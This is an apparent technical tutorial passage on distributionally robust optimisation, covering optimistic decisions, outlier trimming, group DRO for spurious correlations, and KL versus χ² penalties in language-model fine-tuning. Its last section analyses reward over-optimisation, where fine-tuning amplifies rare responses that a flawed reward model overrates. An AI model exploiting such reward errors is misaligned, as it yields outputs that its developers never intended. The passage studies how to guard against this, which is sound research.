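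The reported levels cannot both be exact. The highest expected reward of any order is 190.9, for an order of 250, so 193 is too high. Simulation error may be the cause. The reward on a single day has a standard deviation of about 250, so an average over 5,000 simulated days would typically be off by 3.5. If Gotoh and colleagues evaluated all the orders on the same simulated days, most of that error cancels in the difference of 4.

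### What the gain costs

The optimistic order is also more sensitive to errors in the model. Gotoh and colleagues define *worst-case sensitivity* as the rate at which the expected reward falls when the distribution starts to move from P̂ towards its worst case. For smooth φ-divergences, this equals the variance of the reward on the sample divided by φ″(1). Near δ = 0, caution lowers this sensitivity and optimism raises it, in proportion to δ. Since the best δ is of order 1/n, optimism adds sensitivity of order 1/n for a gain of order 1/n². In the inventory test, the variance of the reward rose considerably at the optimistic setting.

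A cautious decision-maker who uses a small positive δ lowers the sensitivity in proportion to δ but lowers the expected reward on the sample only in proportion to δ². This is a reason to use DRO even where ordinary training would give slightly more reward.

The planner also has to work out whether to be cautious or optimistic, because ρ depends on the unknown distribution. Gotoh and colleagues tried the *bootstrap*, which resamples the data with replacement and picks the δ that does best across the resamples. They used 500 datasets of each size and 50 resamples of each dataset. With 30 observations, the bootstrap found the right sign of δ 88% of the time. With 15, it did so 49% of the time, no better than chance, and its average estimate was 0.014 when the best value was −0.0016. The gain is largest in small samples, where the planner is also least able to tell whether to be cautious or optimistic.

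### Why the gain vanishes in large samples

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021), published at almost the same time, appears to contradict this theorem. The paper proves that no such adjustment, including regularisation, DRO and optimism, can improve on ordinary training in the limit of large samples. The result requires a smooth problem, independent data from one distribution, a fixed number of decision variables, and an adjustment λ that shrinks to zero as n grows.

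Lam compares the whole distribution of the *optimality gap*, the amount by which a decision falls short of the best possible one. For a single decision variable, the gap is approximately

(h/2) × (Y/√n + λK)²

where h is the curvature at the optimum, Y is a normal variable with mean zero that represents sampling error, and K is the direction in which the adjustment pushes the decision. How fast λ shrinks decides what happens:

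- If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the term λK becomes negligible and the adjusted decision does as well as the ordinary one.
- If λ shrinks more slowly, λK dominates and the adjusted decision is worse.
- If λ is a/√n for some constant a, expanding the square adds a positive amount a²K² and a term proportional to aKY. The second averages to zero but makes the gap more variable, so the adjusted decision has a larger gap on average and a riskier one.

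Gotoh and colleagues' best δ is of order 1/n, so it falls under the first case. It yields a gain of order 1/n² at any finite n, but this becomes negligible relative to a gap of order 1/n as n grows. They pointed out in an earlier version of their paper that Lam's approximation leaves out the change in the decision's variance, which is an important source of the gain, but the omitted term is too small to affect the limit.

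Lam adds that even a real average gain is small compared with the change in any one sample. An adjustment of order 1/n can widen or narrow the gap by order n^(−3/2). For the exponential forecast with 1,000 observations, the typical change from one sample to another is about 0.000095, roughly 20 times the average gain of 0.0000045. Someone who makes thousands of such forecasts and cares only about the total could still benefit, but the gain would hardly be noticeable in a single decision.

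Both theorems assume that deployment data come from the training distribution. They are therefore not an argument against an engineer who expects new pumps and knowingly accepts a lower reward on the old ones to protect against the change.

### Using the best case to discount bad records

In the forecasting example, optimism helped by reducing the influence of an extreme observation. Jiang and Xie make this the purpose of their method in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (2021). Their objective is the DOO objective under a different name, and their main ambiguity set is the reverse set from the discussion of contamination, whose members leave out a share ε of the data. The best case leaves out the observations with the highest losses, while the worst case leaves out those with the lowest. With ε = 0.1 in the running example, the best case removes C and a fifth of B, which lowers the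 expected loss from 0.45 to 0.22, compared with 0.50 in the worst case over the same set.

Several methods from robust statistics fit this description. *Least trimmed squares*, for instance, fits a line to the k points out of N that lie closest to it and ignores the rest. This minimizes the best-case expected squared error over all distributions on the N points that give no point a probability above 1/k.

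Jiang and Xie distinguish two kinds of outlier. An *exogenous* outlier is a data point that the true distribution could not have produced, such as a faulty measurement. An *endogenous* outlier is a scenario in which some decisions become extremely costly or impossible to carry out. The data alone may not reveal an endogenous outlier, as one of their examples shows. A planner first chooses x, which must be at least 1. A random number ξ is then drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the planner must choose a y of at most 10 such that |ξ| × y is at least x. The total cost is x + y.

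If ξ is close to zero, no permitted y is large enough, and the cost counts as infinite. Even at x = 1 this happens 8% of the time, so the expected cost is infinite for every decision. The best case deletes the outcomes with the highest cost, and deleting 8% of the probability gives a finite expected cost of 3.05 at x = 1. Trimming the extreme values of ξ would not help, because the infinite costs come from values between −0.1 and 0.1, which look the most ordinary.

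This works only if the set can suppress outcomes. Jiang and Xie call a model *decision outlier robust* if, for every decision with infinite loss in some scenario, the set contains a distribution that avoids the infinite loss. A large enough KL or total variation ball contains such a distribution. A likelihood ball or a contamination set does not, because neither can suppress outcomes. The likelihood ball is therefore poorly suited to discarding records, although it suits a planner who wants to allow for unseen ones.

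Optimistic decisions of this kind are harder to compute than cautious ones. Using the best case usually destroys the convexity that makes DRO problems tractable, because changing the decision can change which observations are worth deleting. *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2024) studies when such problems can be solved by mixed-integer programming, whose yes-or-no variables can record which observations to keep.

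### Deleting first and guarding afterwards

Jiang and Xie also combine the best case with a worst case. To guard against small shifts, they let each observation move up to a distance θ in the direction that increases its loss most. They then average the lowest 1 − ε share of the resulting losses to reduce the effect of outliers.

In the running example, with θ equal to one step, the moves alone give the expected loss of 2.2 found earlier, and deleting the 5% of the data with the highest loss lowers it to 1.79. That 5% is the single observation of C, the only observation within one step of D. A planner who discards it as an outlier therefore loses all protection against D, however high D's loss is.

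In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) assume that the data have been shifted by a small Wasserstein distance, at most ρ, and that a share ε of them may be arbitrarily wrong. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution of limited spread that could have produced such data, and they plan for the worst distribution in it. To test whether a distribution belongs to the set, they ignore the ε share of the data that would have to move farthest to match it, then measure the Wasserstein distance for the rest. Because they choose which data to ignore by distance rather than by loss, a record with a high loss can keep its weight if it lies near the others.

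If the loss of the best decision has slope at most L and the true distribution of d measurements has variance at most 1 in every direction, the resulting decision's excess loss is at most a constant times

L × (ρ + √(dε))

Nietert and colleagues criticise the best-case approach because it requires non-convex optimisation and lacks a proof that its error is as small as possible. Their own guarantee depends on the bound on spread. If a genuine disaster lies too far from the data to satisfy that bound, their set leaves it out too. (Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, use trimming to train classifiers that also have to protect small groups.)

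### Telling an error from a warning

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) distinguishes contamination from distribution shift by when they arise. Contamination enters during data collection, before the decision is made, whereas the distribution shifts afterwards, when the decision is applied to new data. A learner should give less weight to what it saw if the data are contaminated, but may need to give more weight to what it rarely or never saw if the distribution is going to shift.

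The single record of C could be a faulty reading or the first sign of a failure that will become common. A sensor fault and a real breakdown can produce the same high-loss entry, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a repair invoice, a second sensor or a physical limit that the reading violates.

Suppose the engineer can pay to reduce C's loss from 4 to 0. At C's observed frequency of 0.05, this protection is worth 0.20 per entry if the record is genuine and nothing if it is not. If the probability that it is genuine is w, the expected value is 0.20w, so at a price of 0.05 per entry the engineer should buy if w is above 25%. Ordinary training treats w as 1, while the best case with ε of at least 0.05 treats it as 0 whatever the invoice shows.

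Ignoring a genuine outcome can still be reasonable if no available decision would prevent it. In the example with the normal distribution, every permitted x leads to an infinite loss some of the time, so a planner who counts that loss cannot rank the decisions. This reason for ignoring the outcome no longer applies once a decision that would prevent it becomes available.

A rule that deletes costly records is most dangerous under support shift. When the liquid-cooled pumps arrive, the first coolant leak will be one very expensive entry in the log, unlike any other. With ε = 0.05, the best-case rule deletes that entry and every later leak until leaks exceed 5% of all entries. By then, protection against them would be saving 0.5 per entry.

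## Robust training of classifiers: rare groups and bad labels

In classifier training, DRO gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss, whether they are rare cases that the classifier needs to learn or mistakes in the data.

### How robust training reweights examples

Ordinary training gives every example the same weight. Robust training over a divergence ball instead alternates between finding the worst-case weights for the current losses and adjusting the classifier to reduce the weighted loss. The learner can treat the weights as fixed during each adjustment because, by Danskin's theorem, this gives the correct gradient of the worst-case loss.

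In a KL ball, as in the running example, each example's weight is proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where ℓ is its loss. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and a tenth has a loss of 2.1. At a radius of about 0.41, γ is 1, and the tenth example's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.45. In a modified χ² ball, an example's extra weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds the average, as long as no weight would fall below zero. CVaR puts all the weight on the examples with the highest losses.

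### Why a divergence ball may change nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that this procedure tends to lead back to the classifier that best fits the training distribution. Their first theorem concerns the *0–1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that the expected loss is the error rate. If one classifier has a lower error rate than another on the training distribution, it also has a lower worst-case error rate over the ball, unless the ball is so large that both worst-case rates are 100%. The ball can only reweight training outcomes. The proof has three steps:

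1. The worst-case error rate q is the upper probability of the event that the classifier is wrong. As with any event, the worst case scales everything inside it by one factor and everything outside by another.
2. The worst-case rate therefore depends only on the nominal error rate p.
3. This upper probability rises with p. If another classifier has an error rate p′ between p and q, it starts closer to q, so reaching q leaves some of the radius to spare. If p′ is already at least q, its worst case is higher still.

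At a KL radius of 0.5, which Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, the worst-case error rate reaches 100% only for classifiers that misclassify more than 61% of the training data.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 records of sound and faulty pumps, 50 of them from pumps that run outdoors. An "indoor" classifier gets every indoor pump right and every outdoor pump wrong, so its error rate is 5%. A "balanced" classifier gets 10% wrong in both places. In a modified χ² ball of radius 0.2, their worst-case error rates are 14.7% and 23.4%, so the learner picks the indoor classifier even though it gets every outdoor pump wrong.

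Classifiers are usually trained on a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as cross-entropy, because the 0–1 loss gives no useful gradient. The second theorem covers the usual substitutes and assumes that the learner knows the training distribution exactly and can represent any classifier. Under these assumptions, some robust solution predicts the most probable label for every input, as the best ordinary classifier does. Suppose 70% of pumps with a certain reading are sound, but a robust classifier calls all of them faulty. Its loss is higher on the sound pumps, so the worst-case distribution would raise their weight by at least as much as that of the faulty ones. "Sound" would still be the more probable label, so "faulty" could not have been the best prediction.

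The third theorem drops both assumptions and applies to two-class problems with finite data and any differentiable model, including neural networks. If robust training settles on a classifier, ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle on it too. A steeper loss gives high-loss examples more influence on the classifier. With the logistic loss and a KL ball at γ = 1, for instance, the steeper loss is the exponential loss. If a classifier's score favours the wrong label by 5, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148. Ordinary training with either loss aims at the best classifier for the training distribution, but the exponential loss is much more sensitive to outliers.

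### Tying the weights together

Hu and colleagues identify two causes. First, classification uses one loss for training and a different, two-valued loss for testing. In regression, where the two losses are usually the same, a steeper loss can make predictions more robust, although outliers can still distort them. Second, the ball lets the weight of each example vary independently. For the balanced classifier, the worst case adds weight to exactly the pumps that the classifier gets wrong, wherever they are, which no real change in the plant is likely to do.

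Their remedy is to sort the examples into categories and give all the examples in a category the same weight. This assumes that the categories may become more or less common while the examples within each one stay the same. The user chooses the categories, which could be classes, subclasses such as types of flu, or the times and places of data collection. For a modified χ² ball that is not too large, the worst-case error rate becomes

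error rate + √radius × standard deviation of the error rate across categories

where each category counts in proportion to its size. With indoor and outdoor pumps as the categories, the order of the two classifiers changes:

| Classifier | Error rate | Worst case, free weights | Worst case, tied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 5% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Balanced | 10% | 23.4% | 10% |

Hu and colleagues compared the methods using linear classifiers, a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of each dataset. They tested shifts in class proportions on eight datasets, and the next table gives the error rates in percent for four of them. "Worst case" is the worst-case test error with tied weights.

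| Dataset | Error, ordinary training | Error, free weights | Error, tied weights | Worst case, ordinary training | Worst case, free weights | Worst case, tied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

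Tied weights had the lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets, and on all four in a second test with shifts between subclasses. This measure favours them because it uses the same set of shifts as their training. Free weights had a higher ordinary error than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, and a lower worst-case error in only two.

### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also tie the weights within groups but put no limit on how far the groups' shares can change. Their ambiguity set contains every mixture of the group distributions. Expected loss is linear in the mixing weights, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group:

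worst-case loss = highest mean loss in any group

This method is called *group DRO*. In the pump example, the worst-group error is 100% for the indoor classifier and 10% for the balanced one.

Sagawa and colleagues use it against *spurious correlations*, patterns that hold for most training examples but not for the task in general. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Each combination of label and misleading feature is a group, and training requires knowing the group of every example.

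The table gives test accuracy in percent for a standard image network.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
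| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

With standard settings, group DRO did nothing for CelebA. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, and once the loss is close to zero in every group, changing the weights has almost no effect. The network has memorised the blond men in the training set without learning to recognise new ones. (Sagawa and colleagues describe the unregularised results as similar to ordinary training in general, but the gain on Waterbirds was 17 points.)

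*Regularisation* keeps the network from fitting every training example, so it has to make some errors, and the training objective determines which groups they fall in. Sagawa and colleagues regularised by either putting a much stronger penalty on large network weights or stopping training early. With the strong penalty, ordinary training got only 36% of the rarest Waterbirds group right on the training data, because the group's 56 images hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO got 97.5% of its worst group right in training, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while the stronger penalty did not help.

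The model still generalises less well on small groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the user tunes. The amount added for a group of 56 examples is ten times that for a group of 5,600, so training puts more weight on the smaller group.

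### Groups missing from the training data

Group DRO cannot raise the weight of a group with no training examples. If the training images had included no waterbirds on land, there would have been no loss to average for that group, and a classifier that looked only at the background could have seemed perfect. Naming the group in advance would not have helped. An outcome with zero probability in every training group also has zero probability in every mixture of those groups, so it cannot "pop", meaning gain positive probability in the worst case.

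A group can also be present in the training data but poorly represented by its examples. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the groups' shares change and the examples within each group move. An example in a group of size n can move at most ε/√n, so examples in small groups can move furthest. Their method measures distance between the network's internal representations of the images and keeps labels fixed. When they changed which minority-group examples were in the training and test sets, existing methods failed but theirs still did well.

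This set can include a waterbird on an unfamiliar stretch of land if the network represents it much like a familiar one, but, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge, the set cannot add an entirely new group.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Part of group DRO's original lead came from weak results for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues reported that ordinary training reached 60.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 41.1% on the worst CelebA group. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reproduces benchmark figures of 69.1% and 57.6%, which are still far below the 86.0% and 88.3% that group DRO reached with early stopping.

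*Deep feature reweighting* needs less computation because it keeps an ordinarily trained network and retrains only the last layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally did more to correct reliance on spurious correlations, probably because it can change the whole network, but took longer to train. On one artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about half, but lowered it on the majority groups.

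Newer methods may not need accurate group labels. *Tabular foundation models* are networks pretrained on many data tables and then adapted to a new one. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts them with a robust objective and estimates the groups from the data. The method's worst-group accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, was 72.57%, compared with 71.79% for group DRO with the true groups. Giving the new method the true groups raised this only to 73.66%.

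The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of method. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares ways of dividing four datasets into groups. Some divisions improved worst-group accuracy, and others lowered it below that of ordinary training. This happened with both group DRO and resampling, which draws examples from small groups more often. If the pump records had been divided by manufacturer instead of location, and each manufacturer had the same share of outdoor pumps, the indoor classifier would have had a 5% error rate in every group and looked better than the balanced one.

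### Rare examples and wrong labels

All these methods become less reliable when some labels are wrong. Suppose 20 of the plant's 950 indoor records have the wrong label. The indoor classifier now has high losses on 70 examples, 50 from outdoor pumps and 20 from labelling mistakes. CVaR over the worst 7% gives more than a quarter of its weight to the mistakes, and the losses alone don't show which examples are mislabelled.

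Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and χ² training both did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one round to the next. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining examples, the robust methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made the robust methods much worse but hardly affected ordinary training.

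The experiment shows that a few high-loss examples can spoil robust training, but not that those examples were errors. Removing the fifth of the data with the highest loss also removes people whose labels are correct but hard to predict.

### Trimming before guarding

Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO, assumes that a share ε of the training data may be outliers. It takes the best case over which examples those are, then the worst case over a divergence ball around the rest:

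min over ways to delete a share ε of:  max over Q in the ball around the remaining data of E_Q[loss]

The ball can be used without naming the groups. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, the average loss over the worst share α of examples, the CVaR, is at least as high as the average loss in any group. Lowering the CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on every group's average loss. In practice, the learner sorts a batch of examples by loss, discards the top share ε and trains on the highest losses that remain. In the running example with outcomes A to D, CVaR over the worst 10% is 2.5. Trimming 5% first removes the single C and lowers CVaR to 1.

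The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| χ² | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ² with trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but the gain for χ² on CelebA is well within the margin of error. Average accuracy in that case fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, contrary to Zhai and colleagues' statement that DORO consistently improves both measures. Trimming also made training steadier. In a separate run on CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across rounds of training fell from 21 to 17 points for CVaR and from 19 to 13 for χ², though both remained above the 9 points for ordinary training.

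DORO trains without group labels, but these results depended on group labels in the validation data, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the version of each model that did best on the worst group. They also tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

### Limiting outliers by distance

Bad records can also be recognised by distance. Nietert and colleagues use an outlier-robust set that limits how widely the true distribution can spread. To compute the worst case over this set, they score each record by moving it to wherever its loss is highest after subtracting two penalties, one for the distance moved and one for the new position's distance from the centre of the data. They then drop the lowest-scoring share ε and average the remaining scores. A remote outlier is likely to be dropped, because it incurs a large penalty for its distance from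 the centre if it stays put and for movement if it moves back.

They tested this on linear regression with ten variables, multiplying the inputs by 8 and the outcome by −64 in 10% of the training records. The method did well when they set it to allow for 10% or 20% bad records. With no allowance, it becomes ordinary Wasserstein DRO, whose error in this test has no upper limit as the corruption grows. Overestimating the share of bad records did little harm, but the data contained no rare group that the method could have discarded by mistake.

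The earlier error bound for this method grows with √(dε), where d is the number of measurements in each record. Nietert and colleagues replace d with a smaller number k when the loss depends on only k combinations of the measurements. For a linear model that predicts one outcome, k is 1.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) object that a set of this kind treats the outliers as if they might appear in deployment. When the allowance for movement shrinks to zero, the objective becomes a variant of CVaR, which gives more weight to high losses instead of less. The limit on spread still caps the damage, so Nietert and colleagues' bound holds. Li and colleagues also point out that DORO's guarantees apply to the best solution of its objective, and that nobody has shown its algorithm finds such a solution.

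Their own method keeps the two problems apart. An adversary looks at the clean training sample and replaces a share ε of it with anything at all. The goal is to minimise the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution, using only the corrupted sample. They consider models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, with a convex loss whose slope is at most ζ, such as the logistic loss. If inputs can move but labels cannot, the worst case has a simple form:

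average loss + radius × ζ × size of the weight vector

The learner can therefore minimise an ordinary penalised average. Each step of their algorithm needs an average of the inputs, in which each input has a multiplier that depends on its loss. Li and colleagues compute this with a *robust mean*, an estimate that stays accurate when some of the vectors are arbitrary. The limited slope keeps the multipliers small, so a wrong label can have only a limited effect. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the error in the worst-case loss is at most a constant times

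σ × ζ × (size of the best weight vector) × √ε

where σ² is the highest variance of the inputs in any direction. The number of inputs does not appear in the error, though it does affect how much data the method needs.

The error grows with the square root of the corrupted share ε because bounded variance limits how far a small group of inputs can lie from the rest. If a share ε of the inputs lies at distance D from the rest, it adds about εD² to the variance. The variance cannot exceed σ², so D is at most about σ/√ε, and deleting the group would shift the mean by εD, or at most about σ√ε. The learner can't tell whether such a group is real or planted, so an error of this size is unavoidable. With 1% of the data corrupted, √ε is 0.1, and halving the error requires cutting the corrupted share to 0.25%.

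### What trimming costs

A real group that makes up a share ε of the data can look exactly like that cluster. The learner can leave the group out and still meet the √ε guarantee, because the guarantee covers the loss over the whole population and small shifts from that population, but not a deployment in which the rare group becomes common.

The same danger arises with trimming by loss. Suppose the plant's labels are all correct and the learner trims 5% of the records. In the best case for the indoor classifier, the 50 outdoor pumps are removed. That classifier then makes no errors on the remaining data, while the balanced one still gets at least 5% wrong. If half of the plant's pumps later run outdoors, the indoor classifier will get 50% wrong and the balanced one 10%. Training can also exclude examples permanently. Trimmed examples do not affect the classifier, so unless learning from the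 other examples happens to reduce their losses, those losses stay high and the learner trims them again in the next round.

On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy first rose with ε and then fell, peaking at ε = 0.005. The smallest of the 16 groups makes up about 0.008 of the data. If its members had the highest losses, ε = 0.005 could therefore delete more than 60% of the group, and the ε = 0.01 used in several of the other experiments could delete all of it.

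DORO's guarantee for the worst group breaks down at about the same point. Zhai and colleagues prove that this group's mean loss on clean data is at most the larger of two quantities, three times the trimmed CVaR and

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

Here σ is an upper bound on the root-mean-square loss over the clean data. With ε = 0.005, the second quantity is about 1.1σ for a group with a 20% share and about 27σ for a group with a 0.8% share. The 27σ figure is uninformative because a group that small cannot have a mean loss above about 11σ.

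If the learner knows the groups, it can trim within each one. With a limit of 2%, the outdoor pumps would lose one record out of 50. Zhai and colleagues suggest combining their idea with group DRO but leave the design to later work. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers known groups with arbitrary label errors. For a single artificial neuron, its algorithm guarantees a worst-case loss within a constant factor of the best possible. If wrong labels make even the best possible loss high in some group, the guarantee allows a high loss there too. Trimming within groups has a similar weakness. A faulty outdoor sensor could mislabel half of the outdoor pumps, and removing one record would leave most of the errors in place.

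## Fine-tuning language models: how far rare outputs can be amplified

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and most of those probabilities are tiny. Developers first train the model to predict text, then *fine-tune* it by shifting probability towards responses that score well. The scores often come from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Like a classifier, the reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data. If it scores a rare bad response too highly, fine-tuning can make that response common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this over-optimisation and notes that the resulting models can produce nonsense.

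### A best case that the learner brings about

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, typically the model before fine-tuning. For a single prompt, the problem is

maximise over π:  E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref and π give the probabilities of responses before and after fine-tuning, r(y) is the reward of response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

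π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior.

It is also the best-case problem in DOO, with a KL penalty instead of a limit on the KL radius. The weights have the same exponential form as in the KL ball's worst case, with reward in place of loss and 1/β in place of θ.

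An optimistic planner picks a favourable distribution as a guess about the world, and the guess may be wrong. Fine-tuning instead picks the distribution from which the model draws its responses, so the ball limits the model's behaviour rather than the environment's, and the reward is what may be wrong.

Suppose the reference model gives a bad response a probability of one in a million, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 and everything else 0. The table gives the bad response's probability after fine-tuning. The χ² penalty is half the modified χ² divergence, so that it matches KL for small changes.

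| β | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0007% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0011% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.0021% |

Before rescaling, a KL penalty multiplies the probability by exp(1/β), and a χ² penalty multiplies it by only 1 + 1/β. Fixed limits on the two divergences differ in the same way. In the earlier one-in-a-million comparison, the probability reached 9.5% under KL and 0.14% under χ². Neither divergence lets a response's probability rise from zero, but this offers little protection when the reference model gives almost every response some probability.

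Developers disagree on whether they need the penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that without it the optimal model is degenerate and puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however rare they were before fine-tuning. Yet *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several groups that got better results without the penalty (β = 0), and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports the argument that dropping it saves memory and lets the model explore. Some of these methods use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, so there should be fewer overrated responses to amplify.

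### Replacing KL with χ²

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak for learned rewards. They modify *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the solution above so that β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) stands in for the reward, then raises this quantity for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Their method, χPO, replaces log t with t + log t, where t is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The added t comes from a χ² penalty. They keep the KL penalty because a χ² penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, which makes the rearrangement fail.

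The case for χ² rests on how reward errors carry over to a new model. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward on responses from the reference model. On responses from π, the average error is at most

ε × √(1 + modified χ² divergence of π from π_ref)

A penalty proportional to the χ² divergence eventually outgrows an error that rises with the square root of that divergence. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this, because KL can stay small while the χ² divergence becomes very large.

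Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, χPO's true expected reward falls short of any chosen comparison model's by at most a constant times

V × exp(2R) × √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, R is the highest possible reward, V limits the range of rewards that the models' probabilities can imply, and |Π| is the number of candidate models. C measures coverage as the average ratio of the comparison model's probability to the reference model's, over responses drawn from the comparison model. The learned model therefore does nearly as well as any model that the data cover well. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the candidate model that the data cover worst.

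The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard model in which the odds of preferring a response grow exponentially with its advantage in reward. It also assumes that the reference model generated the responses being compared, and that the candidates include the ideal solution. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know.

In one of their examples, which uses ten labelled pairs, the reference model gives half of its probability to a decent response worth 0.5. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, get 5% each, and the remaining responses are worth 0. About 12% of such datasets contain neither rare response, so the learner can't tell which one is good. If it guesses wrong, then at β = 0.1 the KL solution gives the worthless rare response a probability of 94%, and χPO gives it 26%. The average true reward, which was 0.30 before fine-tuning, falls to 0.03 under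 KL and rises to 0.36 under χPO.

A better choice of β would mostly fix the KL result here, bringing it to about 0.33. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which DPO, even with its best β, improves far more slowly than χPO as the amount of data grows.

They tested both methods on summarising online posts with a model of about one billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

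| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row shows the usual setting, where the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a weak penalty, but comparing methods at equal β favors χPO because it adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty.

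### When KL is enough

Later theoretical results are more favorable to KL. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, good coverage of a single model, the best one under the penalty, is necessary and sufficient. The data needed for a shortfall of ε grow only as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in Huang and colleagues' bound. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate with the arguments of KL reversed, and finds that it worsens to 1/ε² as the penalty weakens. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies sequences of decisions under a similar coverage assumption.

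These results do not refute Huang and colleagues, because they change the question in two ways. The learner in the 2025 analysis uses pessimistic reward estimates, so it marks down responses with little data before the KL penalty applies. The analyses also score a model by its reward minus the KL penalty, so staying near the reference model counts as success. The coverage they rely on can also be poor. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio can be as large as exp(1/β), which is nearly 500 million at β = 0.05.

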